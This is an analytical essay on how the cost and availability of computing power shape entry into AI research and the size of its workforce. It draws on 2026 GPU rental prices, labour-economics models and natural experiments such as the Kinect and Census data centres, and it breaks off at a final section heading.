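# How access to computing power affects who enters AI research and how many researchers the field can have

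## Computing power and the ways into AI research

Computing power, or "compute" in the AI field, is the processing power available for training, running and studying AI models. Most AI research runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at the same time. Manufacturers developed them to draw images in video games, but the same ability suits neural networks, because training one consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Researchers usually budget compute in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so ten GPUs running for a day use 240 GPU-hours.

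The cost of computing time may affect who becomes an AI researcher and who stays one. A student who knows how to train a model but has no machine to do it on may choose another subject, or take a job at a company that owns the machines. But a would-be researcher also needs a salary, a supervisor and some years of training, and cheaper chips do little to provide any of these. No study traces every step from cheaper computing to more researchers, so the evidence for each step has to be considered separately.

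### Where researchers get compute

The simplest source of computing power is a graphics card in one's own computer, which takes a single payment and involves no application or queue. In late November 2026 TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026) listed the RTX 3060, an older gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory, at $414, and the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card with 32 gigabytes, at $6,500. Memory often limits what the owner can do. A model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, needs 14 gigabytes just to store them at the common two bytes each. That is too much for the cheaper card unless the user compresses the model. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes in total, because the computer also stores the corrections it is making. The owner of the $6,500 card can therefore run the model, look inside it and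 retrain small parts of it, but cannot retrain the whole model by the ordinary method.

Free notebook services such as Google Colab provide a GPU through a web browser for limited sessions, which is enough for coursework and small experiments. University clusters are larger and usually free for students, but students have to belong to the university and wait for a turn. Compute grants from governments, companies or charities can be larger still, but researchers have to apply for them and often need an institutional affiliation.

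Cloud rental looks like the most open route into AI research because in principle it requires only a credit card, but newcomers who can afford it may still find no GPUs available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand capacity had sold out across all GPU types early in the year, and that customers who held it would not give it up even as prices rose.

The last source of compute is an employer. The leading AI companies have far more compute than any university, and they decide what it is used for.

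An outsider can get access to small machines without help, but access to large ones mostly requires already having been admitted to a university, a grant programme or a company. The price of a gaming card or a rented GPU therefore most directly affects people who are not yet researchers, while the size of a cluster more often affects people who already are.

### The price of a unit and the size of a project

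Discussions of whether compute is getting cheaper tend to conflate the price of a unit of compute, such as the dollars needed for a given number of calculations, with the number of units a project needs to be publishable or to lead the field. The unit price can fall for years while the number of units needed rises faster, which makes research at the frontier more expensive.

The best-known case of cheap hardware opening a field dates from 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Their neural network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million images. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) describes training it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards.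 The network was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team split it across both. For 18.2% of the images held back for checking, the correct label was not among a single network's five best guesses. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven similar networks, two of which the team had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection, and had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Nvidia had launched the GTX 580 in 2010 at $499, so a network well ahead of the runner-up could be trained on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards in fewer than 300 GPU-hours. The full winning entry took several times as many hours. Neural networks soon became the dominant method in computer vision, a change sudden enough that later work on publication records treats it as a shock.

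Besides the hardware, the team relied on a large labelled dataset that others had built and on Hinton's decades of work on neural networks. But the ideas had needed faster machines for some time. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* traces many of them to the 1950s and 1960s, and cites a 1990 review by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr that gives slow computers as the reason networks stayed small. The post argues that more compute in earlier decades would have shown sooner which directions were promising, and would have drawn new researchers into the field. The claim about new researchers is plausible, but it is a conjecture about history, and the post doesn't count researchers.

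The amount of computation used to train a leading model has grown far more than the price of computation has fallen. The same post assumes that training a leading model today, of the class of Anthropic's Claude Opus, takes about 10²⁶ calculations. It estimates that this training run would have cost about $12 billion in today's money on Titan, the largest supercomputer of 2012, and would cost $105 million on rented chips in 2026, a 114-fold fall. The Toronto team's two cards would have made about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations if they had run at their theoretical peak for the six days that one network took, and they surely ran slower than that. A leading model in 2026 therefore needs at least 60 million times as many calculations. The two systems do very different things, so this ratio is only a rough gauge of scale, but no plausible correction would bring it near 114.

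The fall in unit price is all that matters to someone who only wants to retrain one of the 2012 networks. At the efficiency that MIT FutureTech assumes, one H100, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, would do the calculations in just over an hour, for less than $4 at late-2026 rents. However, reviewers would not accept the result as new research.

### What a month on four GPUs costs

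A modest project might use four GPUs continuously for 30 days, or 2,880 GPU-hours (4 × 24 × 30). The table shows what this would cost at the rental prices for 28 November 2026 given in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). EconoTimes does not name the index behind its figures, so they are best read as approximate.

| Nvidia chip | Rent per GPU-hour | Cost of 2,880 GPU-hours |
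|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | about $8,500 |
| H200 | $6.88 | about $19,800 |
| B200 | $9.52 | about $27,400 |
| B300 | $10.85 | about $31,200 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the chips differ in speed and memory. A B200 does more than twice as many calculations in an hour as an H100, so a project that needs 2,880 hours on an H100 would need fewer on a B200. The H200 calculates no faster than the H100 and differs mainly in having more and faster memory, yet it rented for over twice as much. A researcher whose model fits on an H100 could therefore pay less than half as much per hour as one whose somewhat larger model needs an H200.

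The same chip can also rent at different prices. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily assessments of GPU rents in late 2026, lists provider, type of service and contract among the things that change the price, besides the generation of the chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction figure for mid-October with a median advertised rate of $3.53. Renting four GPUs for a month would cost about $7,900 at the transaction rate and $10,200 at the advertised rate, and a student without a negotiated contract is more likely to pay the advertised rate.

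By comparison, training a leading model costs an estimated $105 million. The estimate assumes a rent of $1.50 per H100-hour and chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which works out at about 70 million GPU-hours, or some 24,000 of the four-GPU months. At $2.95 an hour, the same run would cost about $207 million. Large laboratories own chips or hold long contracts, so the lower rate may be nearer to what some of them pay. Both figures leave out staff, failed runs and the experiments before the final one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, which is consistent with the estimate's order of magnitude.

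A project planned at the start of 2026 would have cost considerably more by the end of the year. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, using prices from the data company Ornn, found that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January. The firm invests in AI companies and so has an interest in demand appearing strong, but other data also show prices rising. SemiAnalysis put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026.

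Rents gave back part of their rise in November. On-demand rents for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to Ornn data cited in *AI算力市場變天？*, a report by the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews. The report also includes one unnamed executive's account of multi-year rents dropping by 30 to 40%. B200 rents then rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November, according to figures in EconoTimes. These few weeks did not reverse the earlier doubling, but they are a reason not to assume that rents will keep rising as they did this year.

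Gaming cards also became more expensive. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock for each model in ten countries, found a 35% rise in three months. For the RTX 5090, TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026) puts the US price at $9,400 in October, while Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports a price of about $6,900, which is $4,920 above the launch price of $1,999. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) recorded German prices at the end of November that were roughly 15% below their peak of the previous two weeks. Even at the sale price of $6,500, two of Nvidia's best gaming cards cost $13,000, whereas the Toronto team's pair had a list price of $1,000.

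In 2012 AI researchers were a tiny group of customers in a market that existed for gamers, and they benefited from its low prices. By 2026 AI companies were competing for the same parts. Engadget traces the shortage to memory. It reports that data centres were on course to take about 70% of the world's supply of the main type that year, and that the special memory in AI chips uses the same factory capacity as the ordinary kind. Chinese companies short of data-centre chips also competed for the cards directly, buying more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

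Companies that sell access to finished models charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and token prices fell sharply in 2026 even as GPU rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the drop to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether AI became cheaper for researchers depended on their work. Those who test how models answer questions buy tokens, so their costs fell, but those who train models or examine their internal workings need GPUs, which became more expensive to rent.

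### Four sources of more research

Suppose that compute becomes cheaper and more AI research appears. It doesn't follow that there are more AI researchers. *Entry* is a person's first move into AI research, whether from study, another field or another job. *Retention* means that people already in AI research stay in it. Together they fix the size of the field:

researchers next year = researchers this year + entrants − leavers

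A field's total output is the number of researchers multiplied by the average output of each. A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers that gains 150 and loses 100 in a year grows to 1,050. If better access to compute halves the number who leave, the field grows to 1,100, the same as if 50 more people had entered. If better access instead raises each researcher's output by 10%, total output rises by about as much as it would with 105 more researchers, but the field still has 1,050.

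When a professor leaves a university for a company with a larger cluster, the university loses a researcher but the total number in the field stays the same. The professor's output may still change, because they now have more compute and perhaps less freedom to publish. Researchers who study a single university or country can easily mistake such moves for growth or decline in the whole field.

These effects can also offset each other. If established groups use cheap compute to run more experiments per paper, reviewers may start to expect more experiments from everyone, which would leave a newcomer with one graphics card no better off.

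### How large the field is

Conference submissions are the most visible measure of the size of machine learning research. NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, received 3,240 papers in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. These figures count papers rather than people, and one person can be an author on many of them. Researchers may also resubmit a rejected paper the next year or send it to another conference, where it is counted again. Some of the growth presumably comes from people in neighbouring subjects who now send their work to NeurIPS. Submission counts also leave out work that companies keep private.

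The number of AI publications in computer science has grown much more slowly than submissions to the leading conferences. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found about 102,000 publications in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, an increase of roughly 9% a year. The two sets of figures cover different periods, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Conference submissions have probably risen partly because the leading conferences attract a growing share of the field's work, so submission figures alone would exaggerate the field's growth.

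Counting authors comes closer to counting researchers. The organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported more than 75,000 distinct authors on about 29,000 submissions to its main track. Many of these authors may be students who will write one paper and leave the field, or specialists in medicine or physics who helped with a single project. The figure also leaves out engineers who build the systems that research runs on but are not listed as authors.

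Doctorates are the clearest measure of how many trained people enter AI research, but they are also the slowest to reflect change. In the United States and Canada, the share of new computer science doctorates that specialised in AI rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021, according to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023*, which drew on a survey of university departments. A doctorate takes five years or more, so most 2021 graduates had chosen their subject by 2016, and a change in the price of compute in 2026 would hardly show in these figures before the 2030s. The survey also excludes other countries and everyone who enters without a doctorate. AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is so small a field that it could double without visibly changing any of these totals.

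## What labour economics predicts when computing gets cheaper

When equipment becomes cheaper, employers may buy more of it and hire fewer people. But the work also costs less to produce, so customers may want more of it, and employers then need more people. In AI research, the equipment is compute, and the customers are the companies, governments and charities that pay for research.

### The research production function

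A research production function is a formula that relates research output to the inputs behind it. With two inputs it is

Y = F(L, K)

where Y is output, L is the number of researchers and K is the amount of compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this formula to AI and takes L to be the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research. K stands for capital, the economist's word for durable goods that help to produce other goods.

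The simplest models assume constant returns to scale, so twice as many researchers with twice as much compute produce twice as much research. This assumption simplifies the algebra, but in practice output may rise by less because separate groups often pursue the same result.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily research groups can replace researchers with compute, or the reverse. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which groups increase their compute per researcher. The usual formula with a constant σ is

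Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

and a is the weight on labour. At σ = 0 each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, say four GPUs, and a fifth would stand idle. At σ = 1 groups always divide their spending between people and compute in the same proportions, whatever the prices. When σ is very large, either input can do the other's job.

The value of σ in AI research probably depends on what the compute is used for. Compute that runs experiments is of little use without people to design them and interpret the results. But compute can also run AI systems that write code or plan experiments, and these may do work that a group would otherwise hire someone to do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only this second use of compute. It divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, and sets σ between the two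 kinds of task below 1, so a great deal of one kind of work cannot fully make up for a lack of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) alone gives estimates of σ between compute and researchers that range from about zero to 2.6, so the examples below use one low value and one high one.

Some models also include the stock of existing ideas, A, on which new research builds. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used the form

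new ideas = B × K^β × L^γ × A^θ

where B is a constant and each exponent gives the percentage rise in new ideas for a 1% rise in that input. They estimated the exponents for two tasks in computer vision, using 151 models published between 2012 and 2021. Their results imply that a competitive firm doing research with deep learning, the method behind AlexNet and its successors, would be roughly five times more capital-intensive than research in science and engineering in the United States. Capital equipment and software make up only about 4% of what American universities spend on research, and about 15% in physics.

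In Besiroglu and colleagues' model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is n(β + γ)/(1 − β − θ), where n is the population growth rate. With γ = 0.4 and θ = 0.5, values in line with earlier estimates, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 would double the growth rate of ideas. This is because investors can build more computers whenever computers become more productive, whereas population growth doesn't depend on productivity. But the model keeps researchers at a constant share of the labour force, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* holds their number fixed, so neither model can show whether cheap compute draws people into research.

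### How cheaper compute changes the demand for researchers

Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, set out the standard formula for the effect of one input's price on the demand for another, and Angrist (2024), in *Labor Demand*, still teaches it at MIT. Applied to AI research, the percentage change in the number of researchers that employers want when the price of compute rises by 1% is

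s(σ − η)

Here s is compute's share of research costs, and η is the percentage by which funders increase the amount of research they pay for when its cost falls by 1%. A negative result means cheaper compute raises the demand for researchers.

Suppose research groups spend 60% of their money on compute and 40% on people, so s = 0.6, and that σ = 0.5 and η = 1.5. If compute becomes 10% cheaper, the cost of research falls by 6%. Funders then pay for 9% more research, which would take 9% more researchers if methods stayed the same. But groups also shift towards compute, so they need 3% fewer researchers for a given amount of research (0.6 × 0.5 × 10%). Demand for researchers therefore rises by 6%, which matches the formula's elasticity of 0.6 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.6.

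Now suppose σ is 2, so that compute can replace researchers more easily. Funders still want 9% more research, but the shift towards compute reduces the number of researchers needed for a given amount of research by 12%. The formula gives 0.6 × (2 − 1.5) = +0.3, and overall demand for researchers falls by 3%.

Demand for researchers rises if η is larger than σ and falls if it is smaller. A funder with a fixed budget has an η of 1, because it spends the same amount and gets more research for it. A laboratory with a fixed list of questions has an η of 0, so cheaper compute can only reduce its need for people. An AI company may have an η well above 1 if it expects a large return from getting ahead of its rivals. I know of no reason to expect η to be the same across the field, and the same fall in price could lead a company to hire while a government institute doesn't.

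The size of the effect depends on the cost share s. If equipment took 6% of research costs instead of 60%, demand in the first example would rise by 0.6% instead of 6%. Cheaper equipment should therefore matter much less to employment in most sciences than in AI, and less to a theory group than to one that trains large models.

Hamermesh surveyed studies of many kinds of workers and found that employers use more skilled labour when capital such as equipment becomes cheaper. But those studies date from 1984 or earlier, when no machine could do much of a skilled worker's thinking.

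The formula is a linear approximation that works best for small changes. With σ constant at 0.5 and pay unchanged, the exact calculation gives a 6.5% rise in demand for a 10% fall in the price of compute. If the price halves, the exact calculation gives 47%, while the approximation gives 30%. Cost shares shift as prices change, and for this reason Chirinko and Mallick (2011) published corrections to the classic formula in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand*.

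The formula applies to price changes that come from outside the research market, such as those caused by a better chip or a new subsidy. H100 rents rose by 35% in 2026, which in the first example would cut demand for researchers by about 17%. But rents rose largely because AI companies were competing for chips, and such companies probably want more researchers too. Similarly, if rents fall because an AI boom has ended, cheaper compute may coincide with layoffs. The formula also assumes that employers can get as much of each input as they want at the going price, which was not true of GPUs in early 2026.

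### Higher pay or more researchers

Employers may want 6% more researchers and not find them. They then bid up pay, which attracts some people into research and makes employers want fewer. In the first example, the own-wage elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the number of researchers wanted when pay rises by 1%, is

−sσ − (1 − s)η = −(0.6 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 1.5) = −0.9

If the labour supply elasticity is 0.3, a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.3% more researchers. Pay has to rise until supply matches demand: 6 − 0.9w = 0.3w, where w is the percentage rise in pay. Pay therefore rises by 5%, and the number of researchers grows by only 1.5%. The table shows the effects of a 10% fall in the price of compute for both values of σ, with s = 0.6 and η = 1.5.

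| σ | Labour supply elasticity | Pay | Number of researchers | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | +5.0% | +1.5% | +6.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | +1.5% | +4.6% | +8.1% |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.4% | −0.4% | +9.9% |
| 2 | 3 | −0.6% | −1.9% | +9.4% |

These are illustrative linear approximations, not forecasts. In them, output grows most in the two cases where the number of researchers falls, so a rise in the number of papers is weak evidence of a rise in the number of researchers.

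Cheaper compute could also make research more attractive at the same pay. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (Romer 2001) cites work by Scott Stern which found that people with doctorates accept substantially lower pay if they can keep doing science. Some may value good access to GPUs in the same way. If better access made 2% more people willing to do research at any given pay, the first row of the table would change to 3.3% higher pay and 3% more researchers. The increase in researchers would double even though employers' demand was the same.

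The main worry about the supply of researchers comes from experience with research funding in general. Romer notes that spending on researchers equals their number times their average pay, so if their number cannot change, a subsidy that raises spending can only raise pay. Goolsbee looked for this effect in American pay data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of national income. According to Romer's summary, Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised the pay of physicists by 6.2% and of aeronautical engineers by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high.

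Goolsbee also found that pay rose at firms that received no federal money, which crowded out some of their own research. Cheap compute could have a similar effect if a few companies obtain it and hire more researchers, because universities without it would then have to match the higher pay or lose staff.

Unlike a general research grant, a compute grant puts no money directly into pay. Romer considered the argument that research subsidies might work by increasing the use of computers and laboratory equipment, even with a fixed number of scientists. He replied that a government with this aim would do better to subsidise the equipment alone, since most research spending goes on salaries. A compute grant does this, and can raise output by much more than it raises the number of researchers, as the first row of the table shows. Part of the benefit may still end up as higher pay.

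### Training takes years

The supply of researchers responds slowly to pay because training takes years. The economist Richard Freeman described the consequences in 1976 with a "cobweb" model of the market for engineers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates the model with NASA's founding in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but training new ones takes at least about four years, so pay jumps. The high pay attracts many students, and when they graduate at the same time, pay drops. Fewer students then enrol, and a shortage follows the glut.

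With the numbers from the first example, a 6% rise in demand raises pay by 6.7% while the number of researchers is still fixed. If students assume that the higher pay will last and the supply elasticity is 0.3, the workforce then grows by 2%, slightly more than the 1.5% that the market can support. Pay falls back, and the swings soon die out. With an elasticity of 3, the workforce grows by 20%, pay drops to nearly 16% below where it started, and each later swing is larger than the last. Real swings would be much smaller, because one group of graduates cannot change the whole workforce by that much.

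Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, objected that students look further ahead than this. In their model, people choose engineering by comparing the earnings they expect over a career with what other professions offer. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment* explains that this dampens the cycle because when many students are already enrolled, prospective students expect a crowded market and are less likely to enrol. Ryoo and Rosen found that enrolment in American engineering was highly sensitive to career prospects, and that a model in which students have some foresight fitted the data reasonably well. They concluded that governments should not subsidise training ahead of demand unless they can forecast the market better than the people in it.

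Foresight may help doctoral students less. Participants in the workshop behind the National Academies report pointed out that doctoral students have to look much further ahead than undergraduates, and that research grants create demand for graduate students whether or not there will be jobs for them afterwards. Students starting a doctorate now can also hardly know what GPUs will cost when they finish, since B200 rental prices more than doubled in 2026 before falling by almost a tenth in about two weeks.

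*Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) summarises the classic research as finding that the supply of scientists and engineers is probably inelastic in the short run but quite elastic over a longer time. For example, when oil prices and starting salaries rose in the early 2000s, American universities quadrupled their number of petroleum engineering graduates between 2003 and 2013, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, and almost all were American students. But petroleum engineering is a small field with a well-defined degree, and a fourfold rise is much harder to achieve in a large field.

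AI research can also recruit people already trained in other fields. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) models three sources of computer scientists: new graduates, people in other technical occupations, and foreign workers. The last two can respond within a year or so. But a supply elasticity for one country includes people who move there from another, so it overstates how much higher pay can increase the number of researchers worldwide.

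Romer thought that universities were the main obstacle to training more scientists in the United States. The number of undergraduate computer science degrees rose in the mid-1980s but had fallen back to about its early-1980s level by the mid-1990s, despite the spread of personal computers. About 12% of white students entered university intending to study natural sciences and 9% engineering, but only 8% and 5% of graduates took degrees in those fields. He suggested that departments had little reason to expand and that harsh grading drove students away. In the mathematics courses he looked at, 54% of students received an A or a B, against 85% in English. He proposed subsidising the supply of scientists through grants to universities that produced more science graduates and fellowships of $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study.

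Ryoo and Rosen think students and universities respond well enough to the market without help, but Romer disagrees. Evidence from petroleum engineering supports Ryoo and Rosen, while the lack of lasting growth in computer science degrees supports Romer. If Romer is right about AI, a government that wants more researchers would do better to fund doctoral places than GPUs.

### The cost of getting in

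Labour supply elasticities describe how people respond to pay, but a newcomer may face a more basic obstacle: the cost of producing a first piece of work that others take seriously. In a simple model, a person enters AI research if

V > T + pm

where V is how much more a research career is worth to them than their next best option, T is the cost of training, including the earnings they give up, p is the price of a GPU-hour, and m is the number of GPU-hours they need before anyone will hire or fund them. They also have to be able to pay for the compute in advance.

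For many people T is far larger than pm. A month on four H100s costs about $8,500, while a doctorate can take five years or more on low pay. Cheaper compute will rarely change the plans of someone whose university supplies a cluster, but it matters more to a person who already has the skills and has little money and no institution.

Suppose 1,000 such people have budgets spread evenly between nothing and $20,000, and each needs the four-GPU month. The month costs $8,500, which 575 of them can afford. If rents halve, the cost falls to $4,250 and about 790 can afford it. But if employers and reviewers then come to expect three times as much compute, the cost rises to $12,750 and only about 360 can afford it, fewer than before rents fell.

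Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both things can happen at once. They write the performance of a model as

performance = f(g(investment))

where g converts dollars into calculations and f converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve g and better algorithms improve f. Either improvement has an access effect, meaning that more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, meaning that those who already spend heavily reach a higher level than before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading groups had moved on to other things.

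Better algorithms can offset higher GPU rents. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance halves every 10 to 25 months. Even if halving takes 25 months, a year's progress would roughly cancel a 35% rise in rents. A newcomer in 2026 may therefore have been able to match the previous year's performance without spending more, despite the GPU shortage.

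Whether cheaper computing helps newcomers depends on what they want to study. Pilz and colleagues note that smaller groups catch up where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, because the leaders cannot improve further. Smaller groups can also avoid the cost of training when a leading company releases an open-weight model. But the gap widens if leaders increase their spending, and training costs at OpenAI rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues were writing about the performance of AI models, so applying their argument to who enters research is an extension of it.

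A contest for jobs can remove the benefit of cheaper compute. Suppose that ten people compete for a job worth $100,000 more to each of them than their next best option, and that each person's chance of getting it equals their share of all the compute the ten use. In the simplest economic model of such a contest, each person spends V(n − 1)/n² on compute, or $9,000, where V is the $100,000 and n is the number of contestants. The formula doesn't include the price of a GPU-hour. If that price halves, each person uses twice as much compute, spends the same $9,000 and still has a one-in-ten chance, so an eleventh person has no more reason to join than before.

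This case is extreme because it assumes that compute alone decides who wins and that the number of jobs is fixed. A researcher with a good idea can outdo one with a large cluster, and a conference can accept more papers when it receives more. The more a subject rewards ideas or careful analysis over scale, the more it should resemble the example in which halved rents let in more people.

### Predictions that evidence can test

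Theory alone cannot settle whether cheaper compute brings more people into AI research, but the different mechanisms would leave different traces.

- If researchers and compute mainly work together, groups that gain cheap compute should hire more people or take on more students. If compute mainly replaces researchers, output should rise while hiring stays flat or falls.
- If supply is inelastic, pay should rise soon after compute becomes cheaper, while the number of researchers changes little. New doctorates should lag by about five years, and people who switch from neighbouring fields should arrive sooner. The doubling of the budget of the US National Institutes of Health offers a similar test in biomedicine.
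- If cheap compute mostly moves researchers between employers, groups that gain it should grow at the expense of groups that don't. A study that compares the two would count each move both as a gain and as a loss, and would overstate the growth of the field.
- If the access effect dominates, a fall in price should bring more first-time authors and more papers from institutions without large clusters, above all in subjects where small models are enough.
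- If the contest dominates, the compute behind a typical accepted paper should grow about as fast as its price falls, and newcomers' share of papers should not rise.
- If researchers value compute as a working condition, some should accept lower pay for a job that offers more of it.

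## Natural experiments and resource surges in other sciences

The cleanest test of whether cheap compute brings people into research would be to give it to randomly chosen universities and count the newcomers a few years later. Nobody has run this experiment in AI. But scientists in other fields have several times gained tools or money for reasons that had little to do with their own plans, and economists have studied what happened after these episodes, which they call natural experiments.

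Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers at universities that got a new machine went from 1.0 to 1.3 papers a year, while researchers elsewhere went from 1.0 to 1.1. The estimated effect of the machine is the difference between the two increases, 0.2 papers a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the machine, which is doubtful if the universities that bought it were already growing.

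Difference-in-differences studies also tend to miss people who enter a field. To compare a person's work before and after a change, economists need people who were already publishing before it. Someone who went into research because of the change has no earlier record and is usually left out of the sample, so even well-designed studies mostly measure how much existing researchers produce.

### Tools that reached some campuses first

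BITNET, an early computer network that carried email and files between universities, started in 1981. Universities joined at different times over the following decade, so economists could compare connected campuses with those not yet connected. Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb's *Restructuring Research* (2008) counted joint papers in seven leading engineering journals and found that a pair of universities became about 40% more likely to collaborate once both had joined. Middle-ranked universities gained the most, mainly by working more with top-ranked ones.

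*The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns* (Ding, Levin and colleagues, 2010) followed 3,114 life scientists at 314 American institutions over 25 years. Scientists published more and found more new co-authors after BITNET reached their campus, and women and people outside elite institutions benefited more than others. Everyone in the sample was already an active researcher, and Agrawal and Goldfarb studied pairs of universities rather than people, so neither study measured entry into research. Both suggest that a cheap shared tool can narrow the gap between strong and weak departments. However, a rich university gains much more from having ten times as many GPUs as a poor one than from having ten times as much email.

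Access to data has also spread campus by campus. The US Census Bureau lets economists analyse its confidential records on firms and households only at secure centres, and it set up 31 of these around the country between 1994 and 2019. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, compared economists whose institution gained a centre with similar economists elsewhere. Use of the confidential data rose by 116 to 118% of its average level. Empirical economists at these institutions also published around 18% more papers in top-ranked outlets.

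Economists without a local centre could already travel to another city or work with a co-author who had access, so the size of the response shows how much a modest inconvenience can deter people. Distance especially hindered researchers at less prestigious institutions. Much of the increase in papers came from economists who never used the data themselves but read their colleagues' findings and took up similar topics and methods.

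Nagaraj and Tranchero tested whether their results could be explained by productive economists moving to universities with data centres, and concluded that they could not. They also found that centres did not systematically open at universities during hiring sprees. But they measured the output of people who were already economists, so the study can't show whether the centres led anyone to become one.

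### A $150 motion sensor

The Kinect is the natural experiment that most resembles the use of gaming cards in AI. Microsoft launched it in November 2010 as a $150 accessory for its Xbox games console. It could track people's movements in three dimensions, which had previously required a special camera costing $10,000 to $20,000 and a lot of custom programming. Within a week a Spanish student had written free software that let any computer read its output, and researchers in robotics, medicine and other fields started using it.

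Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, used this launch to study researchers in computer science and electrical engineering. Their sample had 12,549 people who had already published on motion sensing, 9,590 who took it up only after the launch, and about 161,000 others. From this last group, they drew matched controls with similar publication records, numbers of co-authors and ranges of topics before the launch.

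| Group | Papers a year, 2007–2010 | Papers a year, 2011–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Already working on motion sensing | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Matched controls | 1.21 | 1.15 |
| Took up motion sensing after the launch | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Matched controls | 1.09 | 1.02 |

The regression estimates imply that the specialists published 9% more papers and the researchers who came from other topics published 65% more. The Kinect did much of the work the specialists had done by hand, so their increase is reassuring for anyone who worries that automation makes experts redundant.

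The 65% figure is probably too high. Furman and Teodoridis put researchers in this group if they had published on motion sensing after 2010, as identified by a keyword search. A researcher who wrote many papers in those years, for whatever reason, was more likely to have written one that matched. The group also published 36% more on topics other than motion sensing. Furman and Teodoridis interpret this as a wider benefit of the technology, but the same increase would be expected if many people in the group were becoming more productive anyway.

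This is one of the few studies with any figures on entry. Before the launch, about 1% of new authors in the database had a motion-sensing paper in their first year. That share rose by 31% immediately afterwards and reached as much as 2.5 times its earlier level by 2014. This comparison has no control group, because new authors have no earlier record to match. The figures also show only which topic people started with. A student who would otherwise have written a first paper on radio antennas counts the same as one who would otherwise have left engineering, so the Kinect may have redirected newcomers without adding to their number.

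The study also cannot separate the effect of the Kinect's low price from the effect of reducing the skill needed. The authors think skill mattered more, because $10,000 was not a large sum for an established motion-sensing laboratory, though they accept that the low price may have encouraged outsiders to experiment. They also found that both rich and poor institutions were among those with the largest gains in highly cited papers, which is hard to explain by price alone. If they are right, good free software for training and studying models may bring more people into AI research than cheaper GPUs would.

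### The first computers on campus

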